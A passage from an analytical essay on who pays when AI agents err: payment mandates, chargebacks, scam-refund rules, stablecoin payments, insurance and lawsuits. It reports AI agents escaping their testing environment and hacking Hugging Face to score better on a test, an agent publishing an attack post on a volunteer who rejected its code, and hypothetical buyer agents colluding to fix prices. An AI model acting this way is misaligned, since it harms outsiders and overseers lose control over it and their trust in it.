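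Such checking is worth its cost only if agents fail often enough. Suppose it costs $5 a purchase and catches every mistake, and each mistake would otherwise cost $50. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, checking 1,000 purchases costs $5,000 and saves $50. If one in five goes wrong, the same $5,000 of checking saves $10,000.

Researchers could usefully measure the failure rate by giving agents shopping tasks with known correct answers, putting manipulative text on some of the sellers' pages, and counting the bad purchases. They would need to count purchases that break the user's limits separately from poor choices within those limits, because checking a purchase against the mandate reveals only the first kind. They would also need to repeat the test with each new generation of models, since an error rate from a year ago may not apply to the agents people use now.

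### Whether mandates could support a liability shift

Like the chip rule, a rule for agents could put the loss on whoever skipped a check. If the agent paid $135 under a $120 limit, the wallet or issuer that released the token would bear the loss. If it bought shoes that weren't on the approved list, the merchant that accepted the order would bear it. Each would then have a reason to install the software, as shops had a reason to buy chip terminals.

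Whether an order was what the user wanted often has no definite answer, unlike a chip test, which gives a yes or a no. But whether the order stayed within the signed limits is close to a yes-or-no question, so this difficulty rules out a liability shift that covers every mistake, but not one that covers only broken limits. Visa's chip rule is similarly narrow. The test shows that the genuine card was in the terminal, but not that its owner was holding it or wanted the goods, and Visa made the rule workable by applying it only to counterfeit cards.

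A narrow rule might not cover much, though, because it would apply only to purchases that broke a signed limit. If 600 of every 1,000 bad purchases did so, the rule would deal with most of the problem, but if only 50 did, the other 950 would still be left to today's mix of chargebacks, bank terms and disputes over the agent's authority.

Tying liability to mandates could also give agent providers a reason to write loose ones. An agent that may buy any of 500 shoes from any of 200 shops for up to $500 will rarely break a limit. If the provider pays only for broken limits, it gains from asking the user for more freedom than the task needs. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but a network that tied liability to mandates would also have to set standards for how specific they must be.

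Users are also at risk. A bank could treat a valid mandate the way Anderson says banks treated a correct 3-D Secure password, and reject every complaint about a purchase within the mandate's limits, even if the agent bought the wrong thing because it misread something. To avoid this, the rule could treat a valid mandate as proof only that the user approved certain limits, and leave open whether the agent did its job within them.

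The case for a broader shift is much stronger when the user approves the final basket, as ChatGPT Wallet requires. The record then shows that a particular person saw a specific pair of shoes and its price, and agreed to buy it. AP2 lets a merchant require this approval when the merchant can't tell whether an order meets the user's limits. But the user then has to be present, which removes much of the benefit of telling an agent to wait for a sale.

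### The dispute data that would settle it

Networks could test how well mandates work by having two reviewers independently decide, from the full records of 1,000 disputed purchases, whether the agent followed its instructions. If the reviewers agreed in 950 cases, checking whether an agent obeyed would be nearly as reliable as checking whether a card's chip was read. The records would be of little use if they agreed in only 600, because two people guessing yes or no at random would agree in about 500.

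Agreement between the reviewers isn't enough, because the same bad mandate could mislead them both. For some cases, researchers would also need the user's original request, shared with consent, to see how often the agent changed its meaning before anyone signed the mandate. Comparing the two would reveal mistakes like the Friday deadline, which no later check can find.

Counting only disputes would understate how useful the records are. Suppose that without mandates users would dispute 100 purchases, 60 over broken limits and 40 over poor choices. If the checks block all 60 before payment, only the 40 that a mandate can't settle remain, and the records would appear useless even though they had prevented most of the disputes. Networks would therefore have to publish how many orders the checks blocked, along with the number of disputes and the total number of agent purchases.

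The best evidence would come from introducing mandate checks at a randomly chosen group of merchants before the rest. The networks didn't do this with chips, which is one reason it is still unclear how much fraud the chip rule prevented. If losses and disputes fell at the merchants with the checks, and users didn't bear more of the cost of bad purchases, that would be good evidence for a liability shift for broken limits. But if disputes fell only because banks refused complaints whenever a mandate was valid, the losses would have moved to users.

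## What the private rules owe to the law beneath them

Card networks are a natural example of private ordering that works. Visa can move money from one bank to another without suing anyone, and few disputes reach a judge. But statutes cap American cardholders' losses, and every link between network, bank and merchant is a contract that a court can enforce or refuse to enforce. This makes it hard to tell how much the networks' rules achieve on their own. It helps to look at data-breach lawsuits, which show what courts do when somebody challenges the rules, and at payment systems whose users have less legal protection than cardholders.

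### When a network's rules reach a court

When hackers steal card numbers from a shop, the issuers pay for the refunds and the replacement cards, even if the shop's poor security let the hackers in. Under the networks' rules, issuers can recover part of this cost from the shop's acquirer, which then usually tries to collect it from the shop.

Genesco, a Tennessee company that sells shoes and hats, paid one of these bills and then sued Visa. Hackers had put software on its computers in December 2009 and copied card data for about a year. According to the background in *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, $13,298,900.16. About $10,000 of this was fines, and the rest was to reimburse issuers. The acquirers collected the money from Genesco, which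 had agreed to cover their losses.

Visa's rules allowed this kind of recovery only if the merchant had broken a security rule in a way that could have exposed the card data. An outside investigator found that Genesco had failed three of the industry's twelve security requirements. Genesco disputed all three findings, and a Visa employee who reviewed them disagreed with one. The rulebook allowed appeals only to Visa. Genesco and the acquirers dropped their appeal in October 2012 because Visa had refused to give them information they wanted and they considered the process biased in Visa's favour.

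Because Visa's rulebook gives outsiders no claims, Genesco took over the acquirers' claims and sued in their place. It also sued under California's unfair competition law. In July 2013 the court refused to dismiss the unfair competition claim and a related claim for repayment. As ZwillGen's *Allegations That PCI Fines Violate Public Policy Survive Summary Judgment* (2013) explains, the court reasoned that taking $13 million without a factual basis, and against Visa's own standards, would affect fairness in the card markets. The court did not decide whether Visa had done so.

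In the six months to July 2016, Genesco recorded an $8.9 million gain from settling litigation over the intrusion. If all of that came from Visa, Genesco recovered about two-thirds of what it had paid. Visa had written the rule, decided that Genesco broke it, collected the money and controlled the appeal, so Genesco had to go to court to get a hearing from anyone else.

Issuers had less success when they asked a court for more than the rules gave them. Hackers stole the details of about 2.4 million cards from Schnucks, a Midwestern grocery chain, between December 2012 and March 2013. The networks charged Schnucks more than $1.5 million, which it eventually split with its acquirer and payment processor. Four banks sued Schnucks on behalf of issuers generally and estimated the losses in the tens of millions of dollars. They alleged that more than 300,000 of the cards may have been exposed after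 Schnucks learned of the breach but before it told the public.

In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (Hamilton, 2018), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of the suit. The main obstacle was the economic loss rule. Under this rule, when one business's carelessness costs another only money, and their contracts already deal with that risk, courts generally limit them to the remedies in those contracts.

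The banks replied that they had no contract with Schnucks. Hamilton compared them to firms on a large building site, where a subcontractor may have no contract with a business it delays, but everyone has joined the same network of contracts. The banks had chosen to join the card system and accepted some risk of not being fully reimbursed. Hamilton also thought that the networks' charges already made the companies handling the data, which could prevent breaches at the lowest cost, pay for them.

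That last point is the weakest part of the reasoning, because Hamilton held that what mattered was the existence of a contractual remedy, not its details. The $1.5 million is about 63 cents a card. Suppose issuers had really lost $20 million, and Schnucks could have prevented the breach for $5 million. A shop that expected to pay only $1.5 million would not spend the $5 million. In fairness to the court, nobody had tested the banks' estimate, and the banks had not explained why the networks' reimbursement was inadequate.

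The decision is still a good example of judges deferring to private rules. But the judges were applying Illinois and Missouri law, and Hamilton noted that Minnesota and Washington had passed statutes requiring reimbursement. Another federal appeals court had earlier revived issuers' claims against a payment processor because it was unclear what the contracts gave the issuers.

Courts can also stop a private party from withholding a merchant's money, which is its strongest means of enforcement. After hackers attacked the retailer Spec's, its processor, First Data, withheld $6.2 million of its card takings to cover the networks' charges. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* reports that Spec's won in court, even though it had promised to cover losses from breaking network rules.

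### Why Zelle's banks refused most scam claims

Zelle is an American service that moves money between bank accounts, usually within minutes. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services, which writes rules for the banks that use Zelle, much as a card network does. For years, though, Zelle had no equivalent of the card networks' general process for reversing a payment that the customer regretted.

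Suppose a thief steals a customer's password and sends $1,000 through Zelle. The payment is unauthorised, so Regulation E makes the bank refund it, apart from any share the customer must bear. Now suppose the thief phones, pretends to work for the bank and persuades the customer to send the $1,000. The customer made this payment, so banks treated it as authorised and generally refused a refund. (An agent that a scammer fools creates a similar problem, since its user did give it permission to pay.)

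The banks also had practical reasons to refuse. They told customers to use Zelle only with people they knew, and a scammer can empty the receiving account within minutes. A card issuer can recover money from the merchant's side, but a bank that sent a Zelle payment had no comparable right to take the money back from the receiving bank. Fees on card sales also help pay for fraud, while Zelle payments are generally free for consumers. Some banks worried that easy refunds would attract false claims.

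Political pressure grew in 2022, when a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office found that three banks had repaid only about a tenth of scam claims. From 30 June 2023, Zelle's rules required banks to refund victims of certain impostor scams, such as callers pretending to be from a bank or government agency. Early Warning said this went beyond what the law required.

The CFPB sued Early Warning and three of its owners in December 2024 over their handling of fraud, but dropped the case in March 2025 after a change of administration. New York's attorney general brought a similar suit against Early Warning that August, alleging that users had lost more than $1 billion to fraud between 2017 and 2023.

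Zelle therefore changed a private rule without a new statute, but only after senators had publicised the refusals and the CFPB had begun to consider stronger protection. That makes the change hard to credit to competition. The new rule is also narrow, and someone who sends $300 for concert tickets that don't exist may still get nothing back.

### Mandatory refunds in the United Kingdom

Britain calls these crimes authorised push payment scams, because the victim approves the payment and pushes it out of the account. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims who pay through Faster Payments, the main system for instant bank transfers.

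The sending bank normally refunds the customer within five business days and recovers half from the bank that received the money. Refunds are mandatory up to £85,000 a claim, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. If the bank makes the full deduction on a £10,000 loss, the victim gets £9,900 and each bank pays £4,950. On a £100,000 loss, each bank pays £42,500 and the victim bears the remaining £15,000, unless the sending bank chooses to pay more.

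A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took too little care, but neither this exception nor the deduction applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover card payments, international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges or ordinary disputes about goods. *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, by the consumer group Which?, notes that the regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

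The latest results from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) cover the first 18 months, to 31 March 2026. Victims got back £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in claims that qualified. Banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days and rejected 3 per cent because the customer had not taken enough care.

The improvement across all APP scam losses was smaller. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. This figure is lower than the regulator's because it includes scams outside the rule, such as payments to crypto exchanges. The share ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because they recorded scams differently.

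Frontier Economics also estimated that losses fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The equal split probably contributed, because it made banks that opened accounts for scammers owe half of each refund. Previously they generally didn't have to refund the victims, who were other banks' customers. Losses fell most at the firms where fraud rates had been highest, as one would expect if the rule gave them the strongest new reason to act.

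But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that this type of fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when the payment happened. An investment scam from 2023 can therefore appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. Counting by payment date is better for judging the rule, but it misses recent scams that victims have not yet discovered.

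The case for the rule also depends on how many scammers simply moved elsewhere:

| Estimated yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Lower scam losses covered by the evaluation | +73 |
| Extra costs to payment firms, excluding refunds | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | +17 to +29 |
| Likely further fall in scams that victims have yet to report | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
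| Net effect after both adjustments | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics thinks the true effect is probably positive, because scams would otherwise have grown. That is reasonable, but the estimate leaves out any shift to crypto fraud. There is stronger evidence that more victims got their money back. Total refund costs didn't rise, because lower fraud offset the higher refund rate.

The regulator sees no sign of the carelessness that critics often warn refunds will cause among customers. However, only 24 per cent of consumers in a survey knew about the policy, and protection can't make people careless if they don't know they have it. Carelessness may increase as more people learn about the policy.

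Banks also object to paying for scams that begin on social media or by phone. UK Finance wants online and telecoms companies to take more responsibility, and the PSR plans to publish data on which platforms scammers use. Agent providers present a similar problem, because they may be best placed to prevent a loss but the rule that allocates it does not cover them. According to its *APP scams policy roadmap*, the PSR planned to consult formally on changes in December 2026.

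### Agents that pay with stablecoins

Some agents can pay without a card or a bank. The main method is x402, a protocol from the crypto company Coinbase that is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-unused web error code. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs a tenth of a cent:

1. The agent requests the forecast, and the seller's server replies with a price and an address for payment.
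2. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount of a stablecoin, usually USDC, which is worth about a dollar.
3. A company called a facilitator sends the signed permission to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays the transaction fee.
4. The ledger records the transfer, and the server sends the forecast.

The payment is then final. If the server sends nothing, the agent has no issuer to complain to and no acquirer to charge. The facilitator only passes the payment on and never returns funds. The seller can send the money back, but the protocol doesn't require it to. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists limited accountability and the weak link between payment and delivery among the field's main unsolved problems.

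American law gives people who pay with stablecoins no equivalent of the credit cardholder's right to dispute a purchase. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying the law on electronic transfers to some consumer accounts that hold stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal in May. Even that proposal would have helped mainly with unauthorised transfers and errors, not with a seller who failed to deliver. Contract and fraud law still apply, but a buyer who has paid an anonymous address may not know whom to sue.

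Agents seem to use x402 much less than its payment counts suggest. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a university study by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), covers every x402 payment they could identify on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

Most of these payments were not evidence of independent customers. About 21 per cent were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of linked wallets. Three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, in a campaign that ended in November 2025. Faking activity is cheap because facilitators cover the transaction fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

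x402 was a very small market in June, though use may have grown since. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent buyers to services listed in its main catalogue, and at most $20.3 million of payments were genuine. That upper figure is an annual rate of about $26 million, or roughly $1 for every $83,000 that Americans spent on debit cards without presenting the card in 2023.

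Private services could supply some of the missing protection. An escrow service could hold the payment until the forecast arrived, and an insurer could refund buyers whose sellers cheated them. It is unclear how much of x402's traffic is covered in either way. Companies have so far had little reason to offer such services, because the sums are so small. Nobody would pay an adjudicator to settle a dispute over a tenth of a cent, and half of the catalogue sellers that had received any payment had earned less than $4 in total.

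Spending limits are more practical at this scale. Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBank*, describe a prototype in which an owner gives an agent an allowance *A* for each period of length *w*. If a thief controls the agent's key for a time *T*, the most the thief can spend is

*A* × (⌈*T*/*w*⌉ + 1),

or the balance of the account if that is lower. The brackets mean rounding up, and the extra 1 allows for a theft that begins partway through a period. With an allowance of $50 a day and a thief who keeps control for 36 hours, the limit is $50 × (2 + 1), or $150. The owner needs no court or network to enforce it.

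But a limit caps a loss without reversing it, and it doesn't make an approved seller deliver. AgentBank also pools its users' money and invests part of it, so users could lose money if the investments failed or too many people withdrew at once. Xiang and colleagues cite a crisis in April 2026, when lenders with $1.89 billion on the crypto service Aave could not withdraw for four days. Their design includes rules for sharing such losses, but supervision and deposit insurance also protect ordinary bank depositors.

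### The reply from defenders of private rules

Defenders of private rules can point to several protections that go beyond the law. Hamilton noted that the networks' zero-liability promises exceed federal requirements. Zelle now refunds some scam losses that its banks had treated as the customer's own. The bank TSB promised to refund British scam victims before it had to, and its refund rate was about 80 per cent, the second highest in the market.

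Statutory caps usually take most of the loss off the cardholder already, so zero liability doesn't show what networks would offer if the law left cardholders to bear a $5,000 theft themselves.

A debit card payment for goods that never arrive is a better example for the defenders, because the buyer's right to a refund through the bank comes entirely from the networks' rules. The law may still have helped indirectly, since credit cardholders do have a statutory right and running one procedure for both kinds of card is simpler for a network.

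The table compares the protection for payments that the user approved, which are the closest to an agent's wrong purchase.

| Payment | What the law specifically requires | What private rules add |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | A right to dispute goods not delivered as agreed | Chargeback against the merchant |
| US debit card | No comparable right | Chargeback against the merchant |
| Zelle | Generally no refund | Refunds for some impostor scams |
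| UK Faster Payments | Refunds for eligible scams, up to £85,000 | Some firms refund more |
| x402 | No comparable right | Depends on the seller or service |

Competition can supply protection only if customers notice it and choose accordingly. The British regulator began publishing banks' scam and refund rates in October 2023, which should have helped customers compare banks. Frontier Economics found that the figures probably had little effect on which bank people chose.

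### What the comparisons can support

Zelle and Faster Payments are similarly fast and generally free for consumers, so they are more comparable to each other than to cards, where merchants' fees help pay for refunds. The British result shows that banks can refund scam victims on a free, instant system, at least for the first year. The same rule might not cut American fraud by a fifth, because scammers, banks and customers differ between the two countries.

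The cleanest evidence comes from within Britain before the rule took effect. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, written by a group the regulator set up, and by 2022 it covered about 90 per cent of relevant payments. In 2023 its members refunded 68 per cent of scam losses, while firms outside the code refunded 17 per cent, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee. Both groups used the same payment system under the same law. Firms that joined may have been more generous to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure the code's effect. But it shows that voluntary rules can protect many people while leaving other firms' customers with very little protection, and those are the customers a legal minimum helps most.

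The networks' power to take money quickly does not remove the need for courts. Genesco and Spec's both had to go to court to challenge a charge that the card system had already collected. But Schnucks shows that courts may accept the networks' chosen remedy without asking whether it is large enough.

The comparison with x402 supports much less. It confirms that people can build a payment system with no refund procedure, but someone whose program buys data for a fraction of a cent may reasonably prefer a low price to a right to dispute the payment. A card would be a poor substitute, since each tiny payment would need its own authorisation. A better test would be people letting agents buy $600 plane tickets this way. Buyers would then have enough at stake to pay for escrow or insurance, and we would see whether private firms could offer either at a price people accept.

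## Harm to people who never signed a contract

A user with a useless plane ticket chose the agent, and the airline and the bank both belong to the card system. But an agent can also break into a company's computers, publish lies about someone, fix prices with rivals or steer a delivery robot into a pedestrian. The victim may never have used an agent or dealt with the company behind it, and would then have no payment to reverse and no acquirer to collect from.

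The victim may not know whom to blame. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a free software project, and Shambaugh didn't know who was running the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls this the disclosure problem. The law of agency encourages human agents to reveal whom they act for, so that outsiders know who is responsible. Computer science has mostly considered only the agent and its user.

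Human agents are also personally liable. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an assistant with permission to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150 and may have to pay the extra $50. Software can't pay a debt or a fine, so the money has to come from a person or company behind it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models, agents running on them reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to a separate complaint, covered in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 agents took part and searched for data that would help them score better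 on the test.

Several parties could take OpenAI to court, but they can't all ask for the same things:

| Claimant | Legal basis | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, if it sued | Federal and Californian anti-hacking laws | Compensation for its own losses |
| California, which sued on 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the practices |
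| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that sued on 29 September | Unfair competition | A court order |

California's suit names OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, so they would have to pay. Civil penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. They may also be small, because the state's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. The court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost far more than the penalties.

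OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

LASST had to explain why it could sue over an attack on somebody else, and it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, wants an injunction that would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

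Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power, which Hugging Face's community would use to build cyber defences (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and no rulebook obliged OpenAI to provide the computing power.

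Hugging Face could sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the break-in cost it at least $5,000 in a year. The claim could include the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, and Hugging Face would have two years to file it.

The hard part would be proving intent. The federal law requires intentional access without authorisation, and California's version requires knowing access. OpenAI can say that it never told its agents to attack anyone. LASST argues that people at OpenAI either knew or were wilfully blind. It also cites AB 316, a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. That removes one defence, but the claimant still has to prove every element of the claim.

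A negligence claim wouldn't require intent, but it might not cover purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a large gas leak couldn't recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face might try to avoid that limit by arguing that the agents damaged its systems. A small firm that only lost a week's work because it relied on Hugging Face would have a much weaker case.

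Outsiders also struggle to get evidence, whereas a card network can require its members to hand over transaction records. After the break-in, 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding answers (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. California complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. A private victim without subpoena powers would have to sue to get even that much.

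### Purchasing agents that fix prices

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. The company using the agent could face antitrust action, as well as a separate dispute with the agent's vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

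When buyers agree among themselves on what to pay, the victims are the sellers, who can sue in U.S. federal court for three times their losses plus legal fees. In 1948 the Supreme Court allowed sugar beet growers to bring such a claim against refiners who had agreed on a price for beets.

Suppose three manufacturers each buy 2 million parts a year, and their AI agents agree with one another to pay $9 for a part that would otherwise cost $10. The sellers lose $6 million, and they can claim triple that amount, or $18 million. Each manufacturer saved only $2 million, but any one of them could owe the full $18 million if the others couldn't pay, and federal antitrust law gives it no right to recover a share from them. If each manufacturer pays $50,000 a year for its agent, and the contract limits the AI company's liability to a year's fees, the manufacturer that paid the claim could recover at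 most $50,000 from the AI company.

The sellers still have to prove an agreement. If one agent proposes a $9 limit to the others and they accept, their messages may be enough to prove it. If each agent independently learns that low offers work, the sellers lose the same $6 million but may have no claim, because American law generally doesn't prohibit firms from pricing alike without an agreement.

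A private rulebook is badly suited to harm that falls on outsiders. Card networks have a reason to reduce fraud because fraud makes their product less attractive. Price-fixing by buyers hurts outsiders and benefits the members, so a network of buyers would have little reason to look for it. A network that wanted to stop it could expel an offender, but expulsion wouldn't give the sellers their money back.

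### Why contracts aren't enough

A contract can't take away a stranger's rights. The operators of delivery robots could agree that accident victims must use their claims service and accept at most $10,000. A pedestrian with $200,000 in medical bills can still go to court, because she never agreed to those terms. The agreement also can't make a robot company that didn't join it pay anything.

The damage can also far exceed what the agent provider earned or deposited. An agent that costs $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If the provider has posted a $50,000 bond and the agent causes a $30 million data breach, the bond covers about one six-hundredth of the loss.

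One fault can also cause many losses at once. If an insurer covers 4,000 firms that use the same AI model, for up to $1 million each, a bad update that makes all their agents fail could cost it $4 billion in a week. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

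A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough money to pay what a court awards.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. A $400,000 precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected loss from $1 million to $200,000, so it is worth buying. The table shows what happens if the firm must pay for any accident, but only up to the value of its assets.

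| Firm's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | What the firm saves | Does it spend $400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $200,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | No |

A firm with assets of *A* buys the precaution only if (0.01 − 0.002) × *A* is more than $400,000, so it needs more than $50 million. Making the firm pay only when it was careless lowers that threshold to $40 million, because taking the precaution would then remove its whole expected payment of 0.01 × *A*. The firm with $20 million still wouldn't buy the precaution.

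Insurance could solve this. An insurer that covered the full $100 million at expected cost would charge $1 million a year without the precaution and $200,000 with it. An insured firm would therefore spend $400,000 on the precaution to save $800,000 in premiums. But the firm wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because the premium and the precaution together would cost it $600,000 a year, while doing nothing exposes it to an expected loss of only $200,000. Someone has to make it buy the insurance, and the insurer has to be able to check that it took the precaution.

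OpenAI doesn't have this problem with a break-in that costs a few million dollars, but a start-up with a popular agent might, and so might a volunteer who publishes free agent software. Every AI company would have it if the disaster were large enough.

### What a private scheme could do

A contract can't bind outsiders, but American courts often let an outsider enforce a contract that the parties clearly made for the outsider's benefit. Visa chose to write its rulebook so that outsiders have no claims under it, but a scheme for AI agents could give them claims.

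For instance, a large cloud host could admit an agent only if its provider registered it, posted a $1 million bond and carried $50 million of insurance for anyone the agent harmed. App stores and payment firms could impose the same terms. A victim would look up the agent's registration and send a claim to the insurer, and might be paid within weeks without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer would charge less for agents that passed good tests. If a provider stopped paying its premiums or hid an incident, the host could shut off its agents the same day.

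Most of the card model would still work in such a scheme, including registration, security standards, a solvent party behind each member and the threat of expulsion. These apply to the agent's side, so the victim doesn't need to be a member. The chargeback wouldn't work, because there is no payment to reverse. The standards in Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* could serve as entry conditions.

Private insurers have done similar things. American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory now called UL in the 1890s, when electrical equipment was new and dangerous. Shipowners insure one another against claims by outsiders through mutual associations called P&I clubs. The twelve main clubs cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each club bears the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs share anything above that. A shipowner who can't get cover finds it hard to enter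 ports or charter out a ship, and is in much the same position as a merchant that has lost its acquirer.

Under the clubs' usual terms, a club reimburses a shipowner only after the shipowner has paid the victim, so the victim may get nothing if the owner goes bankrupt first. International treaties on oil pollution fix this for tanker spills by requiring insurance and letting victims claim directly from the insurer. Without a similar right, victims under an AI scheme could also go unpaid if the company responsible went bankrupt.

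*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a version with no courts or companies backing the agents. Agents would build a reputation on a blockchain and stake it as collateral, and code would hold payments in escrow until a task was complete. This could discourage an established agent from cheating its customers, but it does little for an outsider whose server is hacked, because the agent's lost reputation doesn't pay for the repairs. Xu's agents can also create their own identities, so one with a ruined reputation could start again under a new name unless the network required newcomers to post money.

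Exclusion also has limits. It works well against a start-up that needs a cloud host, but a host would be much more reluctant to cut off a leading AI developer that was one of its biggest customers. The Hugging Face attack came from inside a developer's own research environment, so app-store rules for agents wouldn't have applied. Anyone can run free software on their own computer. Hosts may also compete for business by asking for smaller bonds.

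### What insurers cover in 2026

The insurance such a scheme would need is still new, and some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, including defamation, that arise out of generative AI. A narrower form removes cover for only those other harms. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on almost any use, deployment or development of AI.

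These exclusions affect victims as well as policyholders. If a small delivery company's AI agent injures someone, the company's general liability policy may be the only substantial source of compensation. If the policy excludes the claim, the victim may win in court and still be unable to collect.

Some insurers sell dedicated cover instead. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018, a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. In 2025 Armilla launched a product with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers companies sued by customers or others over an AI tool that underperformed. Payment depends on how the tool performs compared with its earlier results, so a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent might trigger a payment, while one that had always been 85 per cent accurate might not.

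The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. An outside auditor checks agents against the standard on matters such as security, reliability and who is accountable for failures. This is close to the remedy needed for Shavell's problem, because the insurer can see some of the precautions before it sets a price. But the insurance is voluntary, and firms that are already careful are probably the most likely to seek an audit.

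A victim can often get paid sooner by its own insurer. A company with a cyber policy can claim for a break-in even if it doesn't know who did it, and its insurer can then pursue the culprit, much as an issuer refunds a cardholder before filing a chargeback. But the victim still pays the premiums, and the AI developer pays nothing unless the insurer wins.

California law bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing. If a court found that a developer had knowingly let its agents hack someone, the developer might lose its cover because of the same finding that made it liable.

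### What the law makes AI companies pay

In the United States, much depends on state law and on whether courts treat an AI system as a product. If they do, a person injured by a defect may not have to prove that the maker was careless. California has let injured bystanders, not just customers, bring such claims since 1969. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but the parties settled before a trial or appeal.

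In a pending case, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT worsened her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She says she reported him to OpenAI, which called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. Her claims, which include negligence, design defect and failure to warn, don't depend on a contract between her and OpenAI.

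States are also trying to hold executives personally liable. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state also sued Altman, the chief executive, personally and asked for damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Personal liability could strengthen deterrence where a company can't pay, though one person's wealth won't cover a very large disaster.

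Defamation by AI has so far been hard to prove. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and Walters couldn't show that it had harmed him. If an agent posted the same accusation publicly, the person accused would have a better case, but would need to find out who was running the agent.

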